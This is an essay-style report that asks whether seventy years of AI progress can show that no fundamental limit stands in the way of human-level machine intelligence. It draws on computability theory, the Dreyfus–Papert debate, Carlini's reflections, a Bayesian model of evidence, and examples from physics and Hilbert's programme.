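# Does progress in AI show whether fundamental limits will stop thinking machines?

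## What would count as a fundamental limit on thinking machines?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as using language, solving problems, recognising objects and learning from experience. The name goes back to *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), in which McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Their starting point was the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate ...". Dartmouth's own history, *The Research Conference Where AI Began*, treats the meeting as the birth of the field, and the conjecture remains the classic statement of the field's goal.

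The words "in principle" matter, because the four acknowledged practical obstacles. They said the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but the bigger problem was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of those machines. Programmers have made much progress since then. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) lists programs that play winning chess and Go, identify objects in pictures, compose music and prove theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove. But nobody has proved that programs will eventually do the rest, and no proof that they cannot has been generally accepted.

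### The argument in steps

Doubts about whether the progress can go all the way often rest on a comparison with other fields. Set out in full, the reasoning is this:

1. AI has progressed for seventy years.
2. Past progress does not guarantee future progress.
3. Other fields progressed for a long time and then met a fundamental limit, as mathematicians did with Gödel's incompleteness theorem and physicists with the speed of light.
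4. So AI might also meet a fundamental limit, somewhere short of a machine that can do what people do.
5. Does anyone know of such a limit for machine intelligence?

Published versions of the argument tend to contain only a step or two. Mind Matters' sceptical article *Futurism Doesn't Learn from Past Experience* (2019) relies on step 2, arguing that a rising curve of technological success does not justify extending the curve indefinitely. Howey draws the analogy in steps 3 and 4 in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, an essay on his personal site. He points to the cosmic speed limit, entropy and doubts about whether mathematics is consistent, and wonders whether intelligence has a ceiling too. His evidence from computing is chess, where the best programs began to level off at a rating somewhere above 3,500. But by his own account, they had surpassed human players before they slowed down. A ceiling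 on intelligence in general would stop machines from matching people only if it were below the level people have already reached.

Step 4 also invites two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The weaker is that a limit is possible. This is true of any unfinished project that nobody has proved will succeed, and it gives no reason to bet either way. The stronger is that we should expect a limit. Supporting that requires either an argument about machines in particular or a reason to think that progress usually hits a limit before it reaches its goal. Gödel's theorem and the speed of light cannot by themselves show that this usually happens, because they were chosen as examples of limits.

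Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes the same distinction in the debate over language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which produce text piece by piece. He argues that saying such a model cannot do something requires a proof, while saying it may be unable to do it is a conjecture or an expression of intuition. By that standard, steps 1 to 4 amount to a conjecture, and any stronger claim has to be supported by the answer to step 5.

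### Two senses of "thinking machine"

To say whether a limit could stop thinking machines, we first have to say what a thinking machine is. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but immediately set that wording aside. He argued that if ordinary usage fixed the meanings of "machine" and "think", a Gallup poll could settle the question, an idea he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game. In the usual simplified version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The computer does well to the extent that the interrogator cannot tell.

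Like Turing's game, the first sense of "thinking machine" concerns what a machine can do. It means a machine that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do, regardless of how it does them. This is usually called human-level machine intelligence. Rapaport separates the question of whether a computer could produce the results of human thought from whether the brain is itself a computer, and holds that AI could succeed even if the brain is not one.

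In the second sense, a thinking machine is a conscious one. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two kinds of consciousness. Information is "access-conscious" when it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. This kind concerns what a system can do, so it falls under the first sense. "Phenomenal" consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to taste coffee or to be in pain. Only the one who has an experience can observe it directly, so no test of performance, however hard, will settle whether a machine has any. A proof that machines cannot feel pain would be very important, but it would not show whether a machine could run a laboratory or write a good novel. From here on, this report uses "thinking machine" in the first sense unless it explicitly mentions consciousness.

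### Three kinds of limit

The word "limit" also needs some sorting, since in ordinary speech it covers everything from the laws of thermodynamics to a shortage of funds.

A fundamental limit is a bound that follows from mathematics or the laws of physics, so no method, effort or money can overcome it. For example, the conservation of energy rules out any engine that runs for ever without fuel, including designs nobody has thought of yet.

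A practical obstacle is a shortage or difficulty that people could in principle overcome. A car with an empty tank has stopped, but nothing in physics prevents it from going further. For AI, the relevant shortages are of data, electricity, money and ideas, and both difficulties that the Dartmouth proposal mentions are practical obstacles. A practical obstacle may still be permanent. Rapaport grants that people may never solve some of the deep problems about cognition, because human ingenuity, time and funding are limited. But he objects to the inference from "no known method does this" to "no method can", which he finds in the work of the critics Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith.

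A limit of a method is a proven bound on one design or technique, which a different design may escape. A propeller works by pushing against air, so it can't carry a craft to the Moon, however powerful its engine. A rocket can make the trip because it carries its own propellant. Computing has many limits of this kind, and Guerzhoy gives a simple example. An n-gram model is an old kind of language program that chooses each word by looking only at a fixed number of words just before it. No such model can add two arbitrary whole numbers, because once the numbers are long enough, some digits that affect the answer lie outside the words it looks at. This limit applies to n-gram models, but not to a short program that adds column by column, as schoolchildren do.

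Deciding which kind of limit a critic has in mind can take some care. Guerzhoy distinguishes five complaints about language models. One is that no computer program could produce language as people do, and another is that any program that did so would need an impossible amount of computation. Either of these, if proved, would be a fundamental limit on computers. Two others concern only language models. They are that the models could not learn the skill from any feasible amount of data, and that their design cannot represent it. Those would be limits of a method. The fifth is that producing human language is not a computational process, in which case no computer could do it, though some other sort of machine might. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments, including some that sound much grander, amount to the claim that language models could not learn the skill from a feasible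 amount of data. He also finds that even the arguments he can state precisely are far from being proved.

A limit can be fundamental and still not count against human-level machine intelligence if people are subject to it too. In theory, one could find the perfect way to play chess by drawing up every possible move, every possible reply, and so on to the end of every game. But Rapaport notes that the complete diagram would take more space and time than the universe contains, so no computer will ever play perfect chess that way. No grandmaster does either, and computers play nearly perfect chess using procedures that settle for a good enough move. A limit stands between machines and human-level ability only if it rules out something that people actually do.

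### Formal systems, Turing machines and computability

Most of the mathematical limits critics have proposed are results about formal systems or Turing machines, so a reader needs some idea of both.

A formal system is a set of starting statements, called axioms, and mechanical rules for deriving further statements, called theorems. In one very small system, the only symbol is a stroke, the only axiom is ||, and the only rule is that you may add two strokes to the end of any row you already have. From || you can derive ||||, and from that ||||||, but you can never derive |||. If we read each row as a number, the theorems are the positive even numbers. But the rule doesn't mention numbers, and someone who had never heard of them could apply it correctly. Logicians therefore distinguish between a statement being provable, which means the rules lead to it, and being true, which means that what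 it means is the case. Mathematicians use far richer systems, with axioms for arithmetic, that work the same way.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It consists of a tape divided into squares, as long as the job requires, a device that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine is in one of a finite number of internal states. The state and the symbol on the current square together determine what the device writes, which way it moves and what state comes next. Four rules are enough to check whether a row of strokes is a theorem of the little system above. The machine starts on the first stroke, in a state we can label "even":

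- In state "even", on a stroke: move right and change to state "odd".
- In state "odd", on a stroke: move right and change to state "even".
- In state "even", on a blank square: print Y and stop.
- In state "odd", on a blank square: print N and stop.

Given ||||, the machine passes through the states odd, even, odd and even, reaches the blank and prints Y. Given |||, it prints N. The same four rules give the correct answer for a row of a million strokes.

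A task is computable if a Turing machine could carry it out, that is, if some step-by-step procedure takes every input to the right output. Checking whether a number is even is computable. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, introduced the idea for numbers, and called a number computable if its decimal expansion is "calculable by finite means". One third is computable because a machine can print the digits after the decimal point using a single rule, "print 3 and move right". The machine never finishes, but it prints any given digit after a finite number of steps.

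According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*'s summary of the 1936 paper, Turing argued that his simple machines could do anything a human being could do by following a definite method. This claim is now called the Church–Turing thesis, named also for the logician Alonzo Church. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "following a definite method" is an informal notion. But several mathematicians who defined computation in quite different ways arrived at exactly the same class of functions, which Rapaport counts among the main reasons for believing the thesis.

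A Turing machine with enough tape and time can compute anything that can be computed by a phone, a data centre or an artificial neural network (a program whose many simple connected units adjust themselves to examples). So if someone proves that no Turing machine can carry out a task, that is a fundamental limit on every digital computer, present or future, regardless of its speed or memory. Such proofs exist, including one in Turing's 1936 paper. People still disagree about whether any of them applies to something humans can do.

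### Does anyone know of such a limit?

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argues that there is "no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI won't succeed". He would count AI as successful if it showed that all, or nearly all, aspects of cognition are computable. He reasons that only a mathematical or logical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. Many people have offered such arguments, but none is generally accepted, as Turing's impossibility proof is.

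Rapaport's thesis is narrow. He does not argue about physical limits, he allows that cognition might be computable even if no one ever manages to build the machine, and he admits phenomenal consciousness as a possible exception. He also says that the lack of a proof today does not show that no proof is possible, and that cognition may quite possibly not be computable. Yet his closing summary goes further and claims there is "no reason to believe that AI will not succeed". That follows only if nothing short of a logical proof can count as a reason. Someone who regards long failure at a task as even weak evidence that the task is impossible will not accept it.

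Rapaport himself raises the further difficulty that mathematical proofs apply to precisely defined objects, and "cognition" is not precisely defined. If so, no one could prove that cognition as a whole is uncomputable, even if it is, and the absence of such a proof is weaker evidence than it first seemed. A believer in the Dartmouth conjecture can make the case by building the machine, and Guerzhoy thinks a human-level language system will probably appear before any formal proof that one is possible. But a sceptic who wants to establish a fundamental limit on computation has to describe a particular human ability exactly and then show that no Turing machine has it. Of the abilities that critics have put forward, mathematical reasoning comes closest to having an exact description already, and Rapaport judges that their arguments about it come nearest to the required form.

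## Can past progress show that no limit lies ahead?

Optimists about AI start from the same seventy years of progress as sceptics. If each advance brings machines closer to doing everything people can do, it seems researchers only have to keep going.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman gave a careful version of this reasoning in *Computers and Thought* (1963), an anthology of early AI papers. They granted that existing programs were at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, and said that the important thing was to keep moving towards the human end. They saw no reason to suppose that researchers would never get there, because nobody had produced any evidence, argument or theorem that showed an insurmountable hurdle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), cited this passage as the plainest statement of a principle he thought dubious, that thinking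 is a continuum.

Rapaport made the same point about the missing theorem decades later. The remark about the continuum adds the argument that what programs have already done is a reason to expect them to do the rest.

### The first-step fallacy

The usual objection to this step comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had seen high hopes fail in machine translation. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) recalled that the work began well. By 1952 researchers had tested a method for translating Russian into English by working through the program's steps by hand. The method used little more than a dictionary that gave one or more English words or phrases for most Russian words. Yet with enough time and effort, an English-speaking expert could usually make good sense of the scientific texts it produced. Researchers then solved thousands of other problems, such as how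 to deal with idioms and how to shrink the dictionary to fit the small computer memories of the time.

Ten years later Bar-Hillel thought the field had reached an impasse. He gave the example of the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", which the grammar allows to be read two ways: either only the neutrons are slow, or the protons are too. An expert reader can usually tell which the author meant, but a program with only a dictionary and rules of grammar cannot. In an earlier report, which Dreyfus quotes, Bar-Hillel had explained why so few people expected such difficulties. Researchers solved so many problems in the first year that a working system seemed close, but those were the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

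Hubert Dreyfus adopted Bar-Hillel's name for the mistake, the "first-step fallacy". By his 2012 definition, given in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), people commit the fallacy when they assume that AI lies at the far end of a continuum and that researchers have been creeping towards it from the start, so that even the most trivial improvement to a program counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. People still talk this way. The paper gives three examples of systems hailed as steps towards something much larger: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

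Feigenbaum and Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered in 1965 that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the Moon. The climber is a little nearer to the Moon, but he has no reason to think that more climbing would get him there. Calling his climb a first step assumes that later steps can complete the journey.

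This is logically correct, since progress so far does not imply that we will reach the goal. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The Wright brothers' aeroplane stayed in the air for twelve seconds at Kitty Hawk. Anyone who called that flight a first step towards crossing the Atlantic was right, but had no more proof than the man in the tree.

Dreyfus also compares AI with alchemy, as his title suggests. The alchemists distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt early on, and after several hundred fruitless years they still refused to believe that they could not turn lead into gold. He rewrites Feigenbaum and Feldman's passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have written it, with the philosopher's stone as the distant milestone and the same assurance that no one has proved it out of reach. The parody is effective, but he also says that people did eventually get gold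 from lead, after they gave up alchemy and learnt to work on the nucleus of the atom. So the alchemists had reached the limit of their method. Dreyfus thought much the same about AI. He expected digital computers to fail at large parts of intelligent behaviour, but he left room for machines of an entirely different sort, for which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

### Hume's problem counts against both sides

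A more general doubt about extrapolation goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen. That inference assumes that the future will resemble the past, and Hume asked what justifies the assumption. Logic can't justify it, because nature could change its course tomorrow without contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because arguing that the future will resemble the past because it always has relies on the same assumption. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, where induction means drawing general conclusions from observed cases.

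Hume's argument about induction implies that AI's past progress does not guarantee future progress, but it applies equally to every other prediction based on past observation. These include the sceptic's claims that programs will always lack common sense because they always have, and that AI will meet a limit because other fields have. Even the conservation of energy is open to the same objection, since physicists believe it because every observation so far has agreed with it. A sceptic who relies on Hume would therefore have to give up the physical limits along with the optimism. Mathematical theorems are an exception, since mathematicians deduce them from axioms, but nobody settles a practical question about the future by theorems alone.

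Everyone has to rely on induction, so an induction should be judged by how good its sample is. Turing made this point against the sceptics in 1950. He listed things that people say no machine will ever do, such as falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream and doing something really new. He observed that people usually offer no support for these claims, and he suspected that they had reached them by induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each of which can do only one narrow job and behaves in very few ways, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing thought many of these limitations came from the very small storage capacity of the machines people had seen. He warned that an induction needs a wide sample, and gave the example of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

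Bar-Hillel's own forecast is open to the same criticism. His 1962 article moves from the impasse to the claim that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He argues that translators resolve ambiguities with background knowledge, and that computers could not conceivably have any counterpart to it. But he offers no proof of the claim about computers, and admits that he put the case dogmatically for lack of space. He also mentions machines that learn, but dismisses the idea as premature at best. Although he warned against extrapolating from early success, he took the fact that nobody knew how to give a computer background knowledge as a sign that it could never be done.

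### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought the same charge against Dreyfus in a long, angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert says that Dreyfus treats three separate claims as one: that there is a limit somewhere to what digital computers can do, that AI has stagnated, and that the limit lies not far beyond what programs already do.

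Papert says that the claim alone that a limit exists somewhere has no bearing on research. No computer can draw a round square or run a procedure that settles every question in the standard language of logic, but neither can people. Even a more significant limit would not matter to researchers until someone said where it was. Paul Armer, another writer whom Dreyfus quotes, had similarly argued that there might be an upper bound for machines, but that there was no evidence it was anywhere near the machines of the day. Dreyfus answered that the current difficulties suggested it was near, so his case came to depend on the stagnation.

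Papert has several objections to that evidence. It came from "the puny machines of the first decade of computer technology", and Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. It was also old, because most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from an anthology of the earliest papers. A newer program beat him at chess while one of his articles was in press. Papert also argues that outsiders can easily misread the purpose of an experiment. Dreyfus had remarked that a computer with an electronic eye and a mechanical arm took minutes to pick up a block, which seemed a bad sign for building a robot that could play ping-pong. Papert replies that the experimenters deliberately chose a slow kind of eye because it made programs easier to write and change. They had since cut the time to a tenth, but he considers that improvement unimportant too, because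 slightly different equipment would reduce the time to a fraction of a second.

Papert then sorts the barriers to AI into four kinds. "Turing Barriers" are things that no finite machine can do. "Theory Barriers" come from what researchers don't yet understand, "Economic Barriers" from a lack of money, and "People Barriers" from a shortage of talented people. Only a Turing Barrier would be a fundamental limit in the sense used here, and the other three are practical obstacles. Papert thought that intelligence depends on a great deal of knowledge, so an intelligent system would have to be large, and he expected money and people to be the main constraints. That view also assumes something about what intelligence consists of, which Dreyfus would not have accepted.

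His best point is that each of the projects Dreyfus counted as a failure had taken far less programming effort than an ordinary new programming language. We would expect such small efforts to fail whether machine intelligence is impossible or possible but very difficult, so their failure gives us little help in choosing between the two views.

Papert insists that AI is not stagnating and that the performance of programs shows steady progress. But a man climbing a tree also makes steady progress until he reaches the top, so steady progress doesn't show that no limit lies ahead. Papert also compares AI with aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes and their successors specialised in metals or mathematics, so that a layman might have thought the field had lost its way. This comparison explains why a healthy field might look stagnant, but it doesn't show that AI is more like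 aviation than like climbing a tree.

### What physics explains about balloons

Nearly six decades later, writers were still using the Moon as an illustration. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) describes a person who tries to reach it by building taller and taller towers. Each tower gets closer, but none will reach it. The person then makes a hot-air balloon, which goes much higher but also falls short, because only a rocket can get there. Carlini, who studies the security of language models and was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote it, says he used to think of language models as something like the balloon.

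Carlini gave up comparing language models to towers and balloons because physics explains why towers and balloons fail. A hot-air balloon rises because the air inside it is lighter than the air around it, so it can't rise where there is no air. No one knows of a comparable law for language models. Critics have named things they think the models will never do, but according to Carlini these limits are assumptions, and when the models pass one, the critics propose another. He himself was once sure that training language models to predict the next piece of a text could never yield coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. He was wrong, and he now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down in advance a specific achievement that would change their mind.

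A fundamental limit may exist before anyone discovers it. Nobody could have cited relativity against a plan for unlimited speed before Einstein worked it out. Carlini accepts this, and he still believes that something fundamental will get in the way of models whose abilities grow exponentially. But he admits to having "no earthly idea" what it will be, and he has no evidence beyond a vague expectation that anything people scale up by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) will run into trouble they didn't foresee.

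This leaves Carlini unsure who bears the burden of proof. Somebody who claims to be able to build a box that does everything a person can do, only better, has to show that it is possible, not just point out that nobody has proved it impossible. But if a trend has already held over six orders of magnitude, and somebody predicts that it will hold over three more, perhaps the doubter has to explain why it should stop. Carlini recommends wide margins of error, and in March 2025 he considered both human-level AI within three years and a plateau lasting five years possible.

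A limit on language models would not necessarily apply to all machines. Carlini gives the example of the vacuum tube, the glass valve that switched currents in early computers. Physics rules out packing a million of them into a square inch, but engineers got around that limit with the transistor.

He also describes a long run of progress that ended without reaching a limit. NASA, the American space agency, began in 1958 with about 0.1% of the federal budget. Its share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within another five and never recovered. Twelve men walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody had been back when Carlini wrote, though an intelligent observer in the 1960s might have expected a Moon base in a few years and people on Mars soon afterwards. The rockets had worked, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the date of the halt but attributed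 it to some limit to rocketry would have been wrong about the cause.

### How much progress should change the odds

Even invented numbers make it easier to see what is at stake in these disputes. Suppose the way to human-level machine intelligence is a road, and a fundamental limit may lie somewhere along it. Let p be the probability, before anyone sets out, that the limit exists. Suppose also that if it exists, it is equally likely to be at any point on the road. If researchers have now covered a fraction x of the road without meeting the limit, how probable is it that the limit exists?

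We can find the answer in a simple case by counting. Imagine 200 roads, each 100 miles long. A hundred of them are clear all the way. Each of the others has a single barrier, at mile 1 on the first, mile 2 on the second, and so on up to mile 100. You are on one of the 200 roads and don't know which, so p is 0.5. You drive 50 miles and meet no barrier. That rules out the 50 roads with a barrier in the first half, which leaves 50 roads with a barrier ahead and 100 without. The probability of a barrier has fallen from one half to 50 in 150, or one third.

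The general formula works the same way. The probability that a limit exists and lies beyond the point that researchers have reached is p(1 − x). The probability that there is no limit is 1 − p. These are the only two possibilities left, and they add up to 1 − px. So the probability of a limit, given that nobody has met it yet, is

p(1 − x) / (1 − px)

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence. The table shows the result for three starting values of p.

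| Probability of a limit at the start (p) | After 1% of the road | After 50% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

On these assumptions, progress always counts as some evidence against a limit, but how much depends on how far it has gone. Someone who starts out giving a limit a probability of 0.5 should lower it only to 0.497 after researchers cover the first hundredth of the road, but to 0.09 after they cover nine tenths. Bar-Hillel's objection is therefore sound when it concerns first steps, but it gets weaker with every further step, and anyone who raised it nine tenths of the way along would be ignoring good evidence.

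No one knows x, the fraction of the road that researchers have covered, because AI has no agreed measure of the road's length. Researchers would already have reached the end if the goal were to play chess, but if it is to do everything people can do, x depends on which abilities one counts and how much weight each gets. Better scores on a set of test problems show that x has risen only if the problems are a fair sample of everything the goal requires.

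### When progress teaches nothing

In two cases the formula breaks down, and progress leaves the probability of a limit exactly where it was.

In one case, the limit is at the very end. Suppose that all hundred barriers stand at mile 100. You can drive 99 miles without ruling out any of them, so the probability of a barrier is still 0.5. The speed of light is a limit of this kind, since a spacecraft could in theory reach 99% of it, but no engine could take it the rest of the way. Dreyfus wondered whether AI might be in this position, with each gain harder than the last. A traveller would at least get some warning of such a limit from the rising effort needed for each gain.

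Bar-Hillel's account of translation suggests something in between. If researchers solve the easy problems first, an insuperable one is more likely to turn up late than early. Suppose the chance that it lies in the first fraction x of the road is x³ instead of x, which puts seven eighths of the chance in the second half. With x³ in place of x in the formula, a starting probability of 0.5 that there is an insuperable problem falls only to 0.47 at the halfway point, instead of 0.33, and to 0.21 after nine tenths, instead of 0.09. Progress is still evidence against a limit, but most of that evidence comes near the end.

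The other case is progress on a different road. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the mistake of thinking that climbing Mount Everest is a good start on a trip to the Moon. The post grants that the climb does shorten the distance to the Moon. Everest is about 9 kilometres high and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so x is roughly 0.00002, and the formula would barely change even if the mountain were the right road. But climbing a much taller mountain would be no better as evidence that people can travel to the Moon, because the climber would reach the top whether or not they can.

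Most people are unsure which road AI is on, and the formula can account for that too. Let r be the probability that the successes so far lie on the road to human-level machine intelligence. If r doesn't depend on whether a limit exists, we can replace x with rx. Someone who starts with p at 0.5, sets r at 0.5, and believes that researchers are halfway along the road if it is the right one should end up with p at 0.43. If they instead set r at 1, they should end up at 0.33. Much of the disagreement between Dreyfus and the optimists is about r. Feigenbaum and Feldman assumed that a single continuum runs from their programs to the human mind, which makes r equal to 1. Dreyfus thought that intelligent activity falls into separate areas and that success in one is no guide to the others, which brings r close to 0 for those other areas.

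A field can take the wrong approach without facing a fundamental limit, just as a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon can still climb down and build a rocket. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy* also describes the opposite mistake of working directly on the real problem without success, when work on neighbouring problems, even ones that look pointless, would gradually reveal its important parts.

### What failure would show

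The same arithmetic, applied to failure, illustrates Papert's point about small experiments. Suppose again that the probability of a limit is 0.5, and that a certain experiment is sure to fail if the limit exists. If the experiment is so small that it would fail nine times in ten even without a limit, its failure raises the probability of a limit only to 0.53. If it is so large and well designed that it would fail only once in ten without a limit, its failure raises the probability to 0.91. So to learn anything about a limit from a stall in AI, we need to know how likely the stall was for ordinary reasons, such as a cut in funding or a shortage of data.

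All of these calculations need a starting value of p, which has to come from somewhere else. Carlini's puzzle about the burden of proof is about what that value should be. Someone who finds the idea of a thinking machine extraordinary might start at 0.9, while someone who thinks that trends of this kind usually continue might start at 0.1. If both agree that researchers have come halfway along the right road, they should now be at 0.82 and 0.05, so they still disagree sharply after seeing the same progress. An estimate of how often long progress towards a goal has ended at a proven limit might bring them closer. Making that estimate would require studying the history of other fields, including the ones that reached their goals.

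## How has progress towards other goals ended at a proven limit?

People who expect AI to meet a fundamental limit usually cite the speed of light and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but these cases differ. Physicists worked out that nothing can travel faster than light, and no vehicle has ever come near that speed. Gödel's theorem, however, stopped a group of mathematicians who thought they had almost reached their goal.

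### A curve that passed the speed of light

The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine (1961), in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, plotted the highest speed people had reached against the date. A runner in 30,000 BC managed about 10 miles an hour, and a rider in 2000 BC about 30. Trains went from 10 miles an hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Aeroplanes started at 30 in 1903, reached 500 in the late 1930s and passed the speed of sound in 1947. Each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, but a new kind always took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. Stine extended it and concluded that vehicles with people on board would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He did not know how they would do it, but inferred that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming.

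The same curve had already led to one very good prediction. By Stine's account, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew it in 1953 and forecast that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. According to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, nobody had the technology for such a flight when the Air Force drew the curve. The air speed record at the end of 1953 was 1,215 kilometres an hour, less than a twentieth of the speed needed for orbit.

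Stine's curve was unusually steep, but steady growth leads to the same absurdity a little later. *Speculative Extrapolation* (2024) starts with the rise in top speed from about 100 kilometres an hour in 1900 to about 30,000 in 1960, or roughly 10% a year. Another sixty years at that rate would have brought vehicles to about 9 million kilometres an hour, just under 1% of the speed of light, and they would pass the speed of light in about 2070. *Ruthless Extrapolation*, a post on the physicist's blog Do the Math, does the same for Atlantic crossings, which got faster by 5.7% a year after the aeroplane arrived. If that had continued, the trip would have taken 19 minutes by 2012, and passengers would be travelling faster than light by 2200. In fact, the time stopped falling at a little over three hours with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which was later retired because it cost too much to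 run.

Nobody could have told from the data available in 1953 that extending the curve to 1957 would give a correct prediction and extending it to 1982 a wrong one. In a mailing-list post about Stine, the writer Damien Broderick (1997) objected that the curve merely joined four or five separate histories. He pointed out that athletes also break records year after year, but no runner will ever cover a mile in a tenth of a second.

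Speeds did level off, and the biophysicist Platt (1965) said so at the time. He wrote of the acceleration in *The Step to Man* that "it is finished". A vehicle travelling at about 17,000 miles an hour is in orbit. Jets could already take civilians almost anywhere on Earth within a day, and rockets were already fast enough to explore the solar system, so Platt thought that further gains would make little difference to how people lived. The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* describes a later chart, shown by the head of Virgin Galactic, on which the top speed of human vehicles has been flat for decades.

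Vehicle speeds plateaued at 17,000 miles an hour for practical reasons, namely cost and a lack of demand. Relativity had nothing to do with it, since that speed is about one forty-thousandth of the speed of light. Progress in vehicles therefore stopped far short of the physical limit, even though it may seem like the natural example of progress reaching one.

### Why more energy stops buying speed

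The speed of light is a real limit, and experiments with electrons show it clearly because electrons have so little mass that a laboratory machine can accelerate them very close to it.

In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². Four times the energy therefore gives twice the speed, and there is no point at which this stops. Einstein's theory of relativity, published in 1905, replaces that formula. As OpenStax's *Relativistic Energy* sets it out, the total energy of a moving body is γmc², where c is the speed of light and

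γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

For a body at rest, γ is 1 and the energy is mc². A body's kinetic energy is its energy above mc², which is (γ − 1)mc².

An electron's rest energy, mc², is 0.511 MeV. (An MeV, or million electronvolts, is the energy an electron gains when a million volts accelerate it.) So an electron with 1 MeV of kinetic energy has a γ of 1 + 1/0.511, or 2.96, which corresponds to 0.94 of the speed of light. Newton's formula gives √(2/0.511), or 1.98 times the speed of light. The same calculation for other energies gives these speeds, as multiples of the speed of light:

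| Kinetic energy of the electron | Speed by Newton's formula | Speed by relativity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 MeV | 0.0626 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 MeV | 1.40 | 0.863 |
| 1 MeV | 1.98 | 0.941 |
| 10 MeV | 6.26 | 0.9988 |
| 15 MeV | 7.66 | 0.9995 |

The two theories agree almost exactly at low energies, so nobody could have noticed the difference by studying only cannonballs and trains. The difference is large at high energies, where raising the electron's energy tenfold, from 1 to 10 MeV, increases its speed by only 6%. As v approaches c, the quantity under the square root approaches zero, so γ and the energy grow without bound, and no finite amount of energy brings the electron to c. The formula contains no term for the source of the push, so the limit applies equally to a rocket, a magnet or something nobody has invented.

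At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bertozzi used an electrostatic generator and a linear accelerator to give electrons between 0.5 and 15 MeV of kinetic energy, and timed them over a known distance. He presented the experiment in a teaching film, *The Ultimate Speed* (1962), and a paper, *Speed and Kinetic Energy of Relativistic Electrons* (1964). Under Newton's laws, the fastest electrons should have travelled more than five times as fast as the slowest, whereas under Einstein's relativity they should have travelled only 16% faster, and none should have outrun light. The measured speeds levelled off at the speed of light, as relativity predicts.

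Bertozzi also checked whether the electrons had received the extra energy, because the machine might have pushed less effectively on electrons that were already moving fast. He did this by measuring the heat they left in the target they hit. Genesee Community College's *Experiment 5*, a laboratory sheet based on the film, says that he made this check in two of the trials. The electrons had received the energy but had not reached the speed that Newton's formula predicts.

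The builders of particle accelerators had been working close to this limit for decades. Platt estimated that the energy of the largest machines rose from about 500,000 electronvolts in the late 1920s to 30 billion in the 1960s, roughly tenfold every seven years. An electron with an energy of 500,000 electronvolts already travels at 86% of the speed of light, so multiplying its energy by 60,000 could raise its speed by no more than 16%. Physicists thought the machines worth building because they wanted the higher energy, which relativity does not limit. TEKS Guide's *Kinetic Energy and the Ultimate Speed Limit*, a school physics text, says that physicists learn a great deal by going from 99% of light speed to 99.9%. Platt expected the price of the machines, not the speed limit, to slow the growth in energy.

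### Hilbert's programme

Mathematics provides a better example of steady progress that ended at a proven limit. In 1921 the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed a way to make the foundations of mathematics secure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program*, he wanted to express all of mathematics in axioms and formal rules, and then prove that they were consistent, meaning that nobody could ever derive a contradiction from them. This seemed urgent because logicians had found paradoxes in set theory, and critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer objected to how mathematicians reasoned about infinite collections. To convince the critics, the proof had to use only what Hilbert called "finitary" methods, meaning simple reasoning about rows of strokes and other symbols that a person can survey completely.

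Hilbert also hoped that the axioms would be complete. A formal system is complete if, for every statement in its language, one can prove either the statement or its negation from the axioms. A complete system for all of mathematics would contain an answer to every mathematical question.

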